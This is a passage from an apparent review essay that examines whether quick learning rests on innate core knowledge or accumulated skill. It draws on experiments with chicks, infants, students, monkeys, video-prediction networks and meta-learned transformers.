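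Rugani and colleagues (2009), in *Arithmetic in Newborn Chicks*, raised chicks with five identical balls. Each chick then watched balls disappear behind two screens and some of them move from one screen to the other. When released, chicks tended to go to the screen that now hid more balls, even if it had hidden fewer at first. This required them to keep track of hidden objects and update the totals.

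Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues (2024) gave chicks evidence against a core principle in *Object Permanence in Newborn Chicks Is Robust against Opposing Evidence*. They raised chicks in chambers with screens for walls, where an object that went out of sight always reappeared somewhere else, as if it had teleported. The chicks saw thousands of these events and not one normal disappearance. They still searched where the object had gone out of sight, just like chicks raised with normal events. A system that only learned the regularities of its surroundings would have searched elsewhere.

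These experiments show that evolution can equip a brain with assumptions about objects before the animal has seen any. They don't prove that evolution did so for humans, who are much less developed at birth than chicks. Newborn babies perceive a partly hidden rod as complete, but only when it moves in rapid jumps, as under a strobe light. Spelke thinks this points to an old structure deep in the brain that babies share with chicks.

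Even a chick's "innate" knowledge could involve learning before it hatches. Before a mouse first opens its eyes, its retina produces waves of activity that resemble what it will see when it moves forward. Spelke suggests that similar activity before birth might imitate solid objects moving and colliding. If so, genes would supply knowledge of objects indirectly, by causing the brain to generate activity that it then learns from.

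### Learning physics from video

Chollet recommended that engineers build core knowledge into their systems by hand. Research on video suggests that a machine can learn at least some of that knowledge.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested a neural network called V-JEPA. During training, the network receives a video with parts blanked out and predicts a compressed description of the missing parts, rather than the exact colour of every pixel. A second part of the network produces the description it has to match, which can leave out unpredictable detail such as the flicker of leaves. The training includes no explicit information that objects exist.

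The testers then applied the reasoning behind looking-time experiments to the network. They showed it the start of a video, let it predict what came next and measured the error. If the error was larger for an impossible video than for a nearly identical possible one, the network scored a point, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple animated scenes in which, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. Untrained copies of the network scored close to 50%. A version trained on only 128 hours of footage, or about two weeks of a baby's waking life, still scored above 70% on each of the principles tested, although it went over that footage many times. Garrido and colleagues concluded that a system does not need built-in core knowledge to understand intuitive physics.

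V-JEPA scored lower on two other sets of videos, at 66% and 62%, and was close to chance on collisions and on whether solid things can pass through each other. The scores were best cases, because for each principle the testers chose the video length on which the network did best.

Later work showed that a high score on IntPhys can mean little. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test with realistic scenes, shadows and moving cameras. The best network, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5%, while people scored 96%. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) examined what V-JEPA 2 predicts where a hidden ball should be. Within about 0.3 seconds of a moving ball disappearing, the prediction was closer to an empty background than to a ball, even though this network scored 84% on the original IntPhys.

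Xie and Alanwar then trained the predicting part of the network for a few thousand steps on artificial scenes of balls going into boxes. Afterwards it predicted the ball correctly when the box opened, and its IntPhys score rose to 93%. Similar training without boxes also raised the score, but it did not teach the network that a ball stays in its box. So a network can score higher on a test of object permanence without getting better at keeping track of hidden objects. Still, the brief training with boxes taught the network something it had failed to learn from an enormous amount of video, so the knowledge itself may not be very complicated.

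A better comparison with babies would train a model on what babies see. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three young children. The trained model scored exactly 50% on IntPhys 2. This is weak evidence about the value of children's experience as training data, because a network trained on more than 1.7 million hours of other video scored only 52% on the same test.

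Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different design in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. Their network receives one frame of a video and a tenth of another frame from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. Since the first frame shows what everything looks like, the visible patches of the second mostly add information about how things have moved. After training on 868 hours of video from children's head cameras, the network was nearly perfect on most parts of a test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or pulls away an object. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. V-JEPA 2, trained on the same children's video, did clearly worse.

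The difference came from two things the researchers built in, the prediction task and short procedures for getting answers out of the network. One procedure, for instance, finds an object's edges by moving a small patch of the picture and checking what the network predicts will move with it. Aw and colleagues call this a form of nativism about learning machinery rather than knowledge. Their results count against the claim that children's experience is too poor to teach them about objects. But the test covers only very short events and leaves out object permanence, the principle that chicks seem to have from the start.

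### Core knowledge in models that use language

Multimodal models, which handle pictures as well as text, learned about the world in a very different order from children. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave 230 of these models about 1,500 questions on 12 abilities that children develop at different ages. OpenAI's o1, the best of the models they report in detail, scored 75% overall, compared with 87% for people. It did better than people on tool use (98% to 92%) but far worse on object permanence (57% to 88%). Larger models were much better than smaller ones at the abilities that children develop late, but only slightly better, if at all, at most of the early ones.

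Li and colleagues also altered 45 questions to reverse the right answer. A model that understood the principle should have done equally well on both versions, but almost none did. Some of the largest models got the ordinary version right and the altered one wrong, so they had probably learned what the answer usually is.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *KidVis* (2026), GPT-5 scored 67% on basic visual tasks and six- and seven-year-olds scored 95%, though the study tested only three children. On *BabyVision* (2026), a similar test, the best model scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%. Some of these failures may come from poor perception. A model that can't follow a line through a tangle may still grasp that lines are continuous.

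The gap has not closed since. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test that requires combining sight and sound. Google's Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65% on the main part, as did a much more specialized network that the researchers had trained to predict sight and sound together. People scored between 84% and 99%, depending on the task.

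### How small the starting knowledge is

If Spelke is right, people start with very little of what they will know as adults. Babies can keep track of only about three objects at a time. In an experiment by Fei Xu and Susan Carey, ten-month-olds watched a toy duck and a shoe come out in turn from opposite sides of a screen. When the screen was removed and only one of them was there, the babies were no more surprised than when they saw both. They had noticed the difference between the duck and the shoe, but did not use it to work out that there must be two objects. Three-month-olds don't yet expect a person who reaches out to be reaching for an object.

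Nobody has measured core knowledge in bits, but a few principles with such narrow limits would be a tiny fraction of what an adult knows. This partly supports the compact-capacity view, since it means people become quick learners from a small inherited beginning. But the systems are specific to their domains, and Spelke and Kinzler explicitly deny that the mind is one general-purpose learner. Spelke argues that children learn so fast because they start with the right few assumptions about each kind of thing. A general learning mechanism may still account for most learning after that, but infant experiments can't measure how much.

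### If the list is wrong

For Chollet's purposes, it would hardly matter if babies learned about object permanence in their first months instead of being born with that knowledge. The knowledge would still be a prior for every adult who attempts a puzzle, because people share what they all learn as babies as well as what they inherit.

Leaving something out of the list would matter much more. Chollet's version of geometry includes whether one thing is inside another, but the system that Spelke and Kinzler describe concerns the walls and surfaces around a person, and young children fail to use it on arrays of small objects. Shapes on a page fit better under forms, which was not on the list in 2007 and is still the least understood system. The core number system is only approximate above about three, so people have to learn exact counting. Adults have also spent years looking at diagrams and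 screens. If the puzzles draw on any of this knowledge without accounting for it, people will seem to learn faster than they do, and a machine that lacks it will seem slower than it is.

The error can also favour machines. Chollet wrote that his kind of test should not be used on systems with more extensive priors than the ones it assumes. By that standard, it was never suitable for language models, which have read more than any person could. Yet these models have come close to full marks on the grid puzzles even though they seem to lack some of what the test assumes, such as a firm grasp of object permanence. Either the puzzles need less core knowledge than Chollet thought, or the models supply it in some other way. In both cases, a person and a model with the same score may have started with very different prior knowledge.

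## Experiments on what adults' and students' quick learning depends on

What adults have inherited is hard to tell apart from what they have learned, and experimenters can't remove either. But they can design a task in which prior knowledge is little use. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* to find out why people learn unfamiliar games so quickly.

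### A video game without the usual cues

In their game, a small figure climbs ladders and jumps between platforms to fetch a key and take it to a door. It has to avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, and it goes back to the start whenever it dies. The researchers told players to finish as fast as possible using the arrow keys, but didn't tell them about the key, the door or the goal. They then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, without changing the layout or the shortest route. They recruited a separate group of 120 people online for each version.

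| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Positions explored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
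| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| All cues about objects hidden | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Nearly everyone who played the original fetched the key before going to the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice creams in place of the creature and the spikes, slowed people down even more.

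Plain blocks still stand out, and people tend to explore what stands out. The decoys removed this clue. The textured backgrounds hid where the figure could stand or climb. Players could still learn what one platform looked like and recognize the others, until the researchers gave every platform and ladder a different look.

Two other changes mattered less. Turning the picture on its side, so that things fell sideways, and reversing the arrow keys each raised the average time to about 3 minutes. The version with no object cues was so unpleasant that many players gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish it only by memorizing it.

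Dubey and colleagues conclude that general assumptions, such as that objects are worth exploring and similar things behave alike, matter more than specific knowledge about keys or spikes. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than it looks because some versions of the game build on others. Hiding the meanings of objects added 2.5 minutes, and the decoys added 3.4 more. Hiding where the figure could stand or climb added 2.9 minutes, and removing similarity added another 2.9. These increases total 11.7 minutes, but hiding everything at once added about 18. Players apparently make up for a missing cue by relying on the others.

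The redrawn games might also have been harder just because the screen was more cluttered. To check this, the researchers tested a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, on a smaller game. It had no knowledge of the world but had a built-in form of curiosity. It finished the game in about 4 million actions, while a standard program came nowhere near finishing after 10 million steps. Hiding meanings, objects or places to stand made no significant difference to the curious program. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption of visual similarity. Clutter therefore seems to explain little of the human slowdown, although it could confuse people without confusing a program.

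Like the earlier test of changed symbols, this experiment can help decide between the two views. People took eleven times as long with the cues hidden, which favours the accumulated-skill view. But they were still quick compared with the program. In the small game, people made about 3,000 inputs a minute. At that rate, they would make about 60,000 inputs in 20 minutes, a small fraction of what the program needed for an easier game. The rest of the human advantage could come from a general ability to learn, or from knowledge that the researchers had left usable, such as what arrow keys do. When the researchers also reversed gravity and shuffled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

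The experiment cannot show where the knowledge came from. Players must have learned that keys open doors, but their interest in objects may come from the core knowledge that infants have. Knowledge also does not always help. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal, went straight to her and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

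*Testing the skill-based approach* describes a theory that people might approach a simple new task by combining general processing steps learned in other tasks and filling in the details. Other models of the mind need either long training or task-specific knowledge supplied by the modeller, so they have trouble explaining why people learn such tasks so fast.

### Whether people who learn one thing quickly learn others quickly

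If learning speed is a general trait, people who learn one task quickly should tend to learn others quickly too, but if people learn by reusing old skills, they may be quick at one task and slow at another that draws on different skills. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow examined this in *The Ability to Learn* (1946), using experiments in which people practised several tasks. How much they improved at one task was only weakly related to how much they improved at others, or to their scores on intelligence tests. Woodrow concluded that there is no single, general ability to learn.

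Later critics, including Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby in 1970, pointed out that gains are hard to measure. A gain is the difference between two test scores, and both scores contain error. If the scores have the same spread before and after practice, the reliability of the gain is:

reliability of gain = (reliability of each test − correlation between the tests) / (1 − correlation between the tests)

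If each test has a very good reliability of 0.9, and scores before and after practice correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the gain is only 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. For two such tasks, the measured correlation between the gains should be about 0.5 even when the true gains correlate perfectly, and a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as about 0.2.

So weak correlations between gains do not prove that there is no general ability to learn. However, gains are also unreliable when everyone's true improvement is about the same, because most of the measured difference between people is then error, and better tests alone will not increase the true differences.

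One way around the problem is to measure each person's learning several times. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) reports four experiments that did this with sequences of movements, which people learn without noticing. Everyone learned, but nobody was consistently better than anyone else. The same task revealed reliable differences in processing speed and in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. The researchers suggest that this kind of learning comes from slow brain changes that happen at similar rates in different people. They acknowledge that the result may apply only to sequences of movements.

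The compact-capacity view could still be right even if people did not differ at all in learning speed, because everyone might have the same mechanism, just as nearly everyone has two working lungs. We can use correlations between people to test whether learning speed varies as a trait, but not whether a shared mechanism is simple.

### Students practising the same skill

In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) found much less variation in how quickly students learn than they had expected. They analysed educational software records of 1.3 million attempts at exercises by nearly 7,000 learners. The 27 datasets covered mathematics, science and language, from elementary school to college. The software gave students feedback on their mistakes, and the researchers divided each subject into small skills.

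Their statistical model works with log odds. If p is the probability of a correct answer, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). The model assumes that every attempt at a skill raises this number by the same amount:

log odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

The starting level and the learning rate both depend on the student and on the skill, so the model can separate students who knew more at the start from those who improved faster.

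Students typically began with about 65% of answers correct, with about 55% in the lower half and 75% in the upper half. They gained about 2.5 percentage points per attempt. According to The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner*, the fastest quarter gained about 2.6 points and the slowest quarter about 1.7. Students who started above average needed fewer than four attempts to reach 80%, and those who started below average needed more than 13. Someone who saw only the number of attempts would think the first group learned much faster.

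Other researchers have found the same pattern. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali (2024), in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"*, applied the model to more than 15,000 students using MATHia, a mathematics tutor made by the company they work for. Learning rates again differed little, though the researchers warned that the model is new and estimated some quantities poorly. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* (2025) reports a similar result for college chemistry. The middle half of students started between 54% and 69%, but their learning curves were nearly parallel.

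If learning rates really are this similar, the accumulated-skill view has difficulty explaining why, because students who know more about a subject should gain more from each attempt. A defender could answer that earlier knowledge has already raised their starting level. That is plausible, but if so, the study can't be used to determine how quickly students reached that level.

Skycak's *Critique of Paper* makes much the same point from his experience of teaching advanced mathematics. Students usually began the exercises after a lesson or a reading assignment, so someone who understood nearly everything in the lesson would start with a high score, and the model would count this as prior knowledge. Suppose one student goes from 75% to 80% in three or four attempts, and another from 55% to 80% in 13. Their learning rates would be similar, about 0.08 and 0.09 log odds per attempt, even if neither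 knew anything about the topic before the lesson. A test before the lesson would help to separate prior knowledge from what students learned in the lesson. The same difficulty arises in deciding whether a language model's pretraining counts as priors or experience.

Skycak also describes a boy who earned the top mark on an advanced calculus exam after about 400 problems and weekly conversations, while students in Skycak's accelerated class did about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6 out of 5. The boy had already talked about mathematics with Skycak for three years, which may explain part of the difference, but the result is still hard to reconcile with nearly equal learning rates.

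He also objects that the rates are not very similar. A gain of 2.6 points is about one and a half times a gain of 1.7, and he calculates that the ratio is about two in log odds. The size of the difference depends on how one summarizes the datasets. The typical gap between students at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 0.018 log odds per attempt, only about a fifth of the typical rate of 0.09.

The most serious challenge so far to the gap itself comes from *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and reproduced the original result, but noticed that one student's learning rate might be calculated from five attempts and another's from 300. People usually improve fastest at the beginning, so a straight line fitted to hundreds of attempts will be much flatter than one fitted to the first few. Long runs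 of practice also dominated some datasets. In one online course, 16% of the runs contained 80% of the attempts.

When Lee and colleagues used only the first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning rates increased in 18 of the 20 datasets they could analyse this way. The median change across all 20 was an increase of 118%. The spread in starting levels hardly changed. In nine datasets, they also analysed short and long runs of practice separately, and learning rates varied more in the short runs in all nine. In a high-school geometry dataset, the average rate in short runs was 0.204, with a standard deviation of 0.103, so a student one standard deviation above average improved about three times as fast as a student one below. In long runs, the ratio was about 1.4.

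The estimate of how much students differ changes so much with the choice of attempts that it cannot show that everyone learns at nearly the same rate. The replications used similar data and the same model, so they probably have the same weakness. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the larger differences are the true ones. Students often stop once they have mastered a skill, or continue because they are stuck, so the short and long runs are not random samples of practice.

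Koedinger himself does not think the finding applies everywhere. He told The Hechinger Report that students probably learn at different rates without well-designed exercises and feedback, since some are better at checking their own work. Good software may do some of that checking for them. Rates also varied more in the language datasets, some of which depended heavily on memory.

### Schooling and fluid intelligence

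Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates of how an extra year of education affects test scores, from studies of more than 600,000 people. They counted tests of reasoning, memory and processing speed as fluid if people could do them without outside knowledge. Studies using each of three methods found gains on fluid tests. Such gains would be surprising if the ability to solve unfamiliar problems were largely separate from acquired knowledge.

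| Method | IQ points per year, all tests | IQ points per year, fluid tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for an earlier intelligence test | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Changes in the length of compulsory schooling | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Birthday cutoffs for starting school | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Studies that adjust for an earlier test score cover the whole range of education and can follow people into old age, when a small benefit from education was still detectable. But the earlier test measures ability imperfectly, and more able children tend to stay in school longer, so some of the apparent benefit may come from ability they already had.

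Changes in the law are better evidence of cause and effect. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study that compared the scores of more than 100,000 men who took a military test at about 19, and estimated a gain of 3.7 points per year of school. Such studies mainly measure the effect on people who would otherwise have left school early, so their results may not apply to someone deciding whether to do a doctorate.

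Studies of birthday cutoffs compare children of almost the same age who are in different school years. They produce the largest estimates of schooling's effect, but they assume that the effect of age within one year continues smoothly into the next. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this kind that checked whether the gains lasted into adulthood. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, later used a related method with 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. School improved the children's fluid intelligence and working memory, and those with genetic variants associated with higher cognitive ability did not gain more than others.

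These results are evidence against the idea that fluid intelligence is independent of what people learn, but they do not show that schooling improves a general learning mechanism. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests that school might raise fluid scores by teaching useful strategies and test-taking skills, or by regularly exercising memory and reasoning. Better strategies would be accumulated skill, whereas years of mental exercise might strengthen a more general ability. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* supports the first explanation. It compared people's scores at age 11 and about 70, and found that education was associated with improvements in particular skills rather than in general ability.

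A fluid test also measures how well someone solves new problems on one occasion, which is different from how fast they improve. *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy?* (2017) examined both among subscribers to an online brain-training service. More educated people scored clearly higher at the start but improved only slightly more over 100 days of training. The subscribers had chosen both their education and the training, so schooling may not have caused even that small difference.

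## Training experiments in which a network learns to learn

Experimenters can control far more of an animal's practice than a person's, and they can control all of a neural network's. Experiments on animals and networks can therefore test directly whether practice on many tasks turns a slow learner into a fast one.

### Harlow's monkeys

In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave rhesus monkeys a long series of simple problems. On each trial, a monkey saw two objects and could move one of them to look for food. The food stayed with the same object throughout a problem, even when the objects swapped sides, and each new problem used two new objects. The monkey could only guess on the first trial of a problem, but the result gave it all the information it needed to choose correctly on the remaining trials.

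In the first eight problems, the monkeys chose correctly on 52% of second trials, about what guessing would produce. By the last 112 of the 344 problems, they were right more than 90% of the time, as Medin reports in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (1972). Harlow described this as learning how to learn. Thomas writes in *Learning to learn* (2019) that the anthropologist Gregory Bateson had drawn hypothetical graphs of such results seven years before Harlow published real ones.

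Harlow thought the monkeys no longer remembered the separate problems and had instead "a generalized ability to learn any discrimination problem", but he underestimated their memory. In a later experiment that Medin describes, four monkeys that had learned 72 pairs of objects still chose correctly about 90% of the time one to seven months later. Harlow may also have overstated the new ability, which his student Marvin Levine summed up as "win-stay, lose-shift". The monkey keeps choosing an object if it had food and otherwise switches. This rule works for any pair of objects but is little use for other kinds of problem.

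Variety in training seems to have mattered. Monkeys that had 2,000 trials on the same six problems were no better at new problems than monkeys without that training. But another group did very well after practising with just four objects in every combination. An object could be right in one problem and wrong in the next, so remembering which objects had been right did not help, and the monkeys had to rely on the latest result.

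Psychologists also used these problems to rank species by learning ability, until they realized that the rankings partly reflected eyesight. One rat was right on only about 60% of second trials after 1,800 visual problems. When Thomas and a colleague used smells in a related task, three rats averaged more than 80% after the first 15 problems.

### Two loops

This kind of training, called meta-learning, has two loops. In the slow outer loop, a training program gives the network a task, measures its errors and changes its weights slightly to reduce those errors, then repeats this for thousands or even billions of tasks. The fast inner loop takes place within a single task, as the network goes from the first example to the last.

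In model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), both loops change the network's weights. The outer loop searches for starting weights from which the inner loop can learn a new task in a few updates. In-context learning keeps the weights fixed in the inner loop. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, think this makes it a kind of pretraining, since only one process ever changes the weights. They also point out that a MAML network can learn words that were not in its original vocabulary, whereas a network with frozen weights has no way to represent them. But language models learn from a prompt with frozen weights, so experiments on in-context learning are more relevant to them.

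### Why the training tasks become a prior

Suppose a program makes each training sequence by picking a task at random from a pool and generating data from it. The network receives the sequence one item at a time and predicts the next item. The outer loop trains the network to minimize its average prediction error.

When training sequences begin in the same way, for instance with three heads in a row, the network receives the same input for all of them. It therefore has to make the same prediction each time, even though what comes next varies. Under the usual scoring rule for probabilities, the best prediction is the actual frequency, which is 0.8 if heads comes next in 80% of these sequences.

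These sequences come from different tasks. A task supplies more of them if it is common in the pool and if it often produces that beginning:

share from a task = (frequency of the task × probability that it produces this beginning) / (sum of the same product over all tasks)

This is Bayes' rule, and the frequency of each task in the pool is the prior. The best prediction averages over the tasks according to their shares:

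best prediction = sum over tasks of (share from the task × prediction for that task)

A statistician who knew the whole pool and used Bayes' rule would make the same predictions. Nobody has to build the rule into the network, because any network with the lowest possible error must make those predictions too. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* notes the same formal connection for networks that learn from rewards.

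The derivation doesn't show that real networks reach the lowest possible error, and they may never do so because their size and training time are limited. It also has no implications for inputs that never occur in training, because errors on those inputs don't add to the training error.

### Learning the bias of a coin

Imagine three identical networks that train on coin tosses. One sees coins with every possible bias equally often. The second sees coins that are nearly all close to fair, and the third sees coins that nearly always land on the same side. Statisticians can describe all three pools with the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). It works as if the learner had already seen a heads and b tails:

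predicted chance of heads = (a + heads seen) / (a + b + tosses seen)

| Coins in training | Prior | Prediction after three heads in three tosses | Heads in a row needed to predict about 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bias equally common | Beta(1, 1) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 30 |
| Nearly all close to fair | Beta(50, 50) | 53/103 ≈ 0.51 | 1,500 |
| Nearly all very lopsided | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 3.1/3.2 ≈ 0.97 | 3 |

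All three networks follow the same formula, yet one needs 500 times as much evidence as another to reach the same prediction. Learning quickly helps with some coins and hurts with others. If the coin has two heads, the network that trained on lopsided coins is almost right after three tosses. But a fair coin also lands heads three times in a row one time in eight, and then that network is badly wrong, while the one that trained on fair coins is almost exactly right. So even when networks learn by the same method, how fast they learn depends on how well their priors match the task.

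A pool with few tasks restricts the network more severely. If the pool contains just two coins, which land heads 40% and 60% of the time, the ideal network for it puts the probability of heads at about 0.55 after three heads, and never above 0.6, even after a thousand heads in a row. It can recognize which of the two coins it has been given, but it cannot learn the bias of any other coin.

### When networks learn from context and when they memorize

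In-context learning appears in language models without anyone aiming for it. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause in the training data. They used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from various alphabets with 20 examples of each. Each training sequence contained eight labelled characters, then one for the network to label.

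Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorizing the labels. In some sequences, called bursty, it could also succeed by looking back through the sequence, because the last character had already appeared three times with its label. To find out whether a network was looking back, the researchers tested it on two new characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random. Memorized labels could not help in this test, and guessing would score 50%.

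The networks learned in context only if the training data were bursty and included many characters that each appeared rarely. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped, as did giving each character several possible labels, as with the monkeys' four objects, and varying the handwriting more. These changes all make memorizing harder. Ordinary text has similar features, since an unusual name may occur several times in one article and then not again for a long time.

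In most of these experiments, networks that got better at learning in context got worse at remembering labels. They did well at both only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in a natural language. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, learned in context, while recurrent networks of the same size, which carry forward a running summary of their earlier inputs, did not.

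In-context learning can also disappear with longer training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) used much the same set-up but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. In-context learning appeared and then faded, while the error on the training data kept falling. The networks could have solved every training sequence using the examples in its context, but they gradually came to rely on memorized labels. This happened in deeper networks too. Training on more characters slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Whether a test showed one of these networks learning from context or recalling memorized labels would therefore have depended on how long the network had been trained.

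### How many tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how large a pool of training tasks has to be before a network can learn tasks outside it. Each task had eight hidden numbers. In each example, the network received eight other numbers, each paired with a hidden one, and the right answer was the sum of the pairs' products plus random noise. After seeing up to 15 examples with answers, the network had to predict the answer to the next one.

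The researchers compared the network with two ideal predictors. The first averages the tasks in the training pool, giving the most weight to those that fit the examples so far. The Bayesian argument implies that a fully trained network should do the same. The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that is ideal when the hidden numbers are drawn from a bell curve.

With up to 64 tasks in the pool, the networks behaved like the optimal predictor for that pool. They were excellent at the training tasks and poor at new ones. With more tasks, they became more like ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more examples of each task moved the networks towards the optimal predictor for the pool, while above it, the same extra training moved them towards ridge regression. So the networks that could learn new tasks had slightly more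 than the lowest possible error in training. Larger networks needed more tasks to reach the threshold, probably because they can memorize more.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the later disappearance. They trained transformers on three kinds of task. One was like the coin example, but with balls of several types drawn from an urn. In all three, the networks moved between a memorizing predictor, whose prior is the list of training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, whose prior is the whole range the tasks came from.

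They explain this as a trade-off between error and complexity. The list of tasks gives a lower error on the training data, but it gets longer as the pool grows, while the general rule stays the same size. Networks tend to find simple solutions first, so with a large enough pool the general rule appears early. With further training, the list's small advantage in accuracy adds up until it outweighs the added complexity, and the network switches to the list. A formula based on this trade-off, with three adjustable numbers, predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training. As the number of tasks increased, the time the general rule lasted grew more than proportionally.

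These results partly support both views of quick learning. The general rule is compact, which is part of why the networks find it. But they find it only after training on thousands of tasks, and when trained on too few, they memorize a list of those tasks instead.

### Combining familiar words

Coins and regression problems are very simple, so success on them might not carry over to anything like language. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John saw Mary" can also understand "Mary saw John". They argued that neural networks offer no explanation of why such abilities go together. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni tried to answer this argument with meta-learning.

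In one experiment, a learner studies 14 phrases in an invented language, along with their meanings as rows of coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, "fep" probably means "repeat three times". The learner then interprets 10 new phrases. People got 80.7% of them right. A transformer with 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, trained on 100,000 such languages and averaged 82.4%. When it gave its most likely answer each time, the best version got everything right. The transformer's average was close to the human score partly because its training data was designed to include the kinds of mistakes people make, at about the human rate.

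Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their method does not prepare a network for languages unlike those in training. On established tests that require longer outputs or new sentence structures, their networks got every item wrong.

Goodale and Mascarenhas found that a network could fail to learn a language even slightly different from those it was trained on. In the training languages, a word such as "fep" could repeat a circle between two and eight times. The network learned new words for these numbers of repeats, though less well for the larger ones. It could not learn a word that meant "nine times" or even "once". When they trained another network without any words for "four times", it could not reliably learn one afterwards, although its training had included words for "three times" and "five times".

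Some failures occur with entirely familiar material. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) retrained the network, and it scored 95.2% on new phrases. But 178 of the 200 test languages used combinations of rule types that had occurred in training. The researchers then tested the network on phrases that alternately applied two familiar rules three times, one that reverses the order of its parts and one that keeps it. The network almost always got the inner part and the final step right when tested on each separately, but for the whole phrase it scored 0% in one arrangement and 2.6% in the other.

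Nobody has tested people on these alternating phrases, and some people might fail too. It seems less likely that they would fail to learn a word for "once". The people in Lake and Baroni's study also did well without first practising on 100,000 invented languages, though they had spent years using a real one.

Networks depend on practice in the same way when the tasks are visual. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) extended Lake and Baroni's method to spatial puzzles. Willkomm and colleagues report that accuracy on three-step combinations fell from 87% to 21% when training left out examples of two-step combinations.

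### An agent that learns new games

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used meta-learning on a much larger scale. Their agent, AdA, moves around a simulated three-dimensional world and has to achieve goals under rules that may be hidden. For example, two objects might vanish when they come close together and leave a different object in their place. AdA gets several attempts at each task and remembers earlier ones, but its weights do not change.

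In the outer loop, AdA trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, and a program kept selecting those that were neither too easy nor too hard for AdA at the time. The team then tested AdA and people on 30 new, hand-designed tasks. Both improved over repeated attempts, and AdA improved at least as fast on most tasks. It typically tried different combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated that solution more efficiently. The comparison may be a little unfair to the people, who complained that the game lagged.

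Here too, agents that trained on a pool of 200 million tasks scored lower than agents of the same size that trained on 25 billion, and the gap was larger for bigger networks. Memory design also mattered. An ordinary recurrent network could not adapt in this world, but adding attention, which let it look back at particular moments in its past, recovered most of the transformer's performance. The recurrent networks in Chan and colleagues' experiments may have failed because they also lacked attention. If so, a network needs a suitable memory mechanism as well as suitable training to learn quickly from context.

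People could solve a few tasks that AdA could not. One required using an object as a tool to move another object, which people find obvious but which almost never came up in AdA's enormous pool of training tasks.

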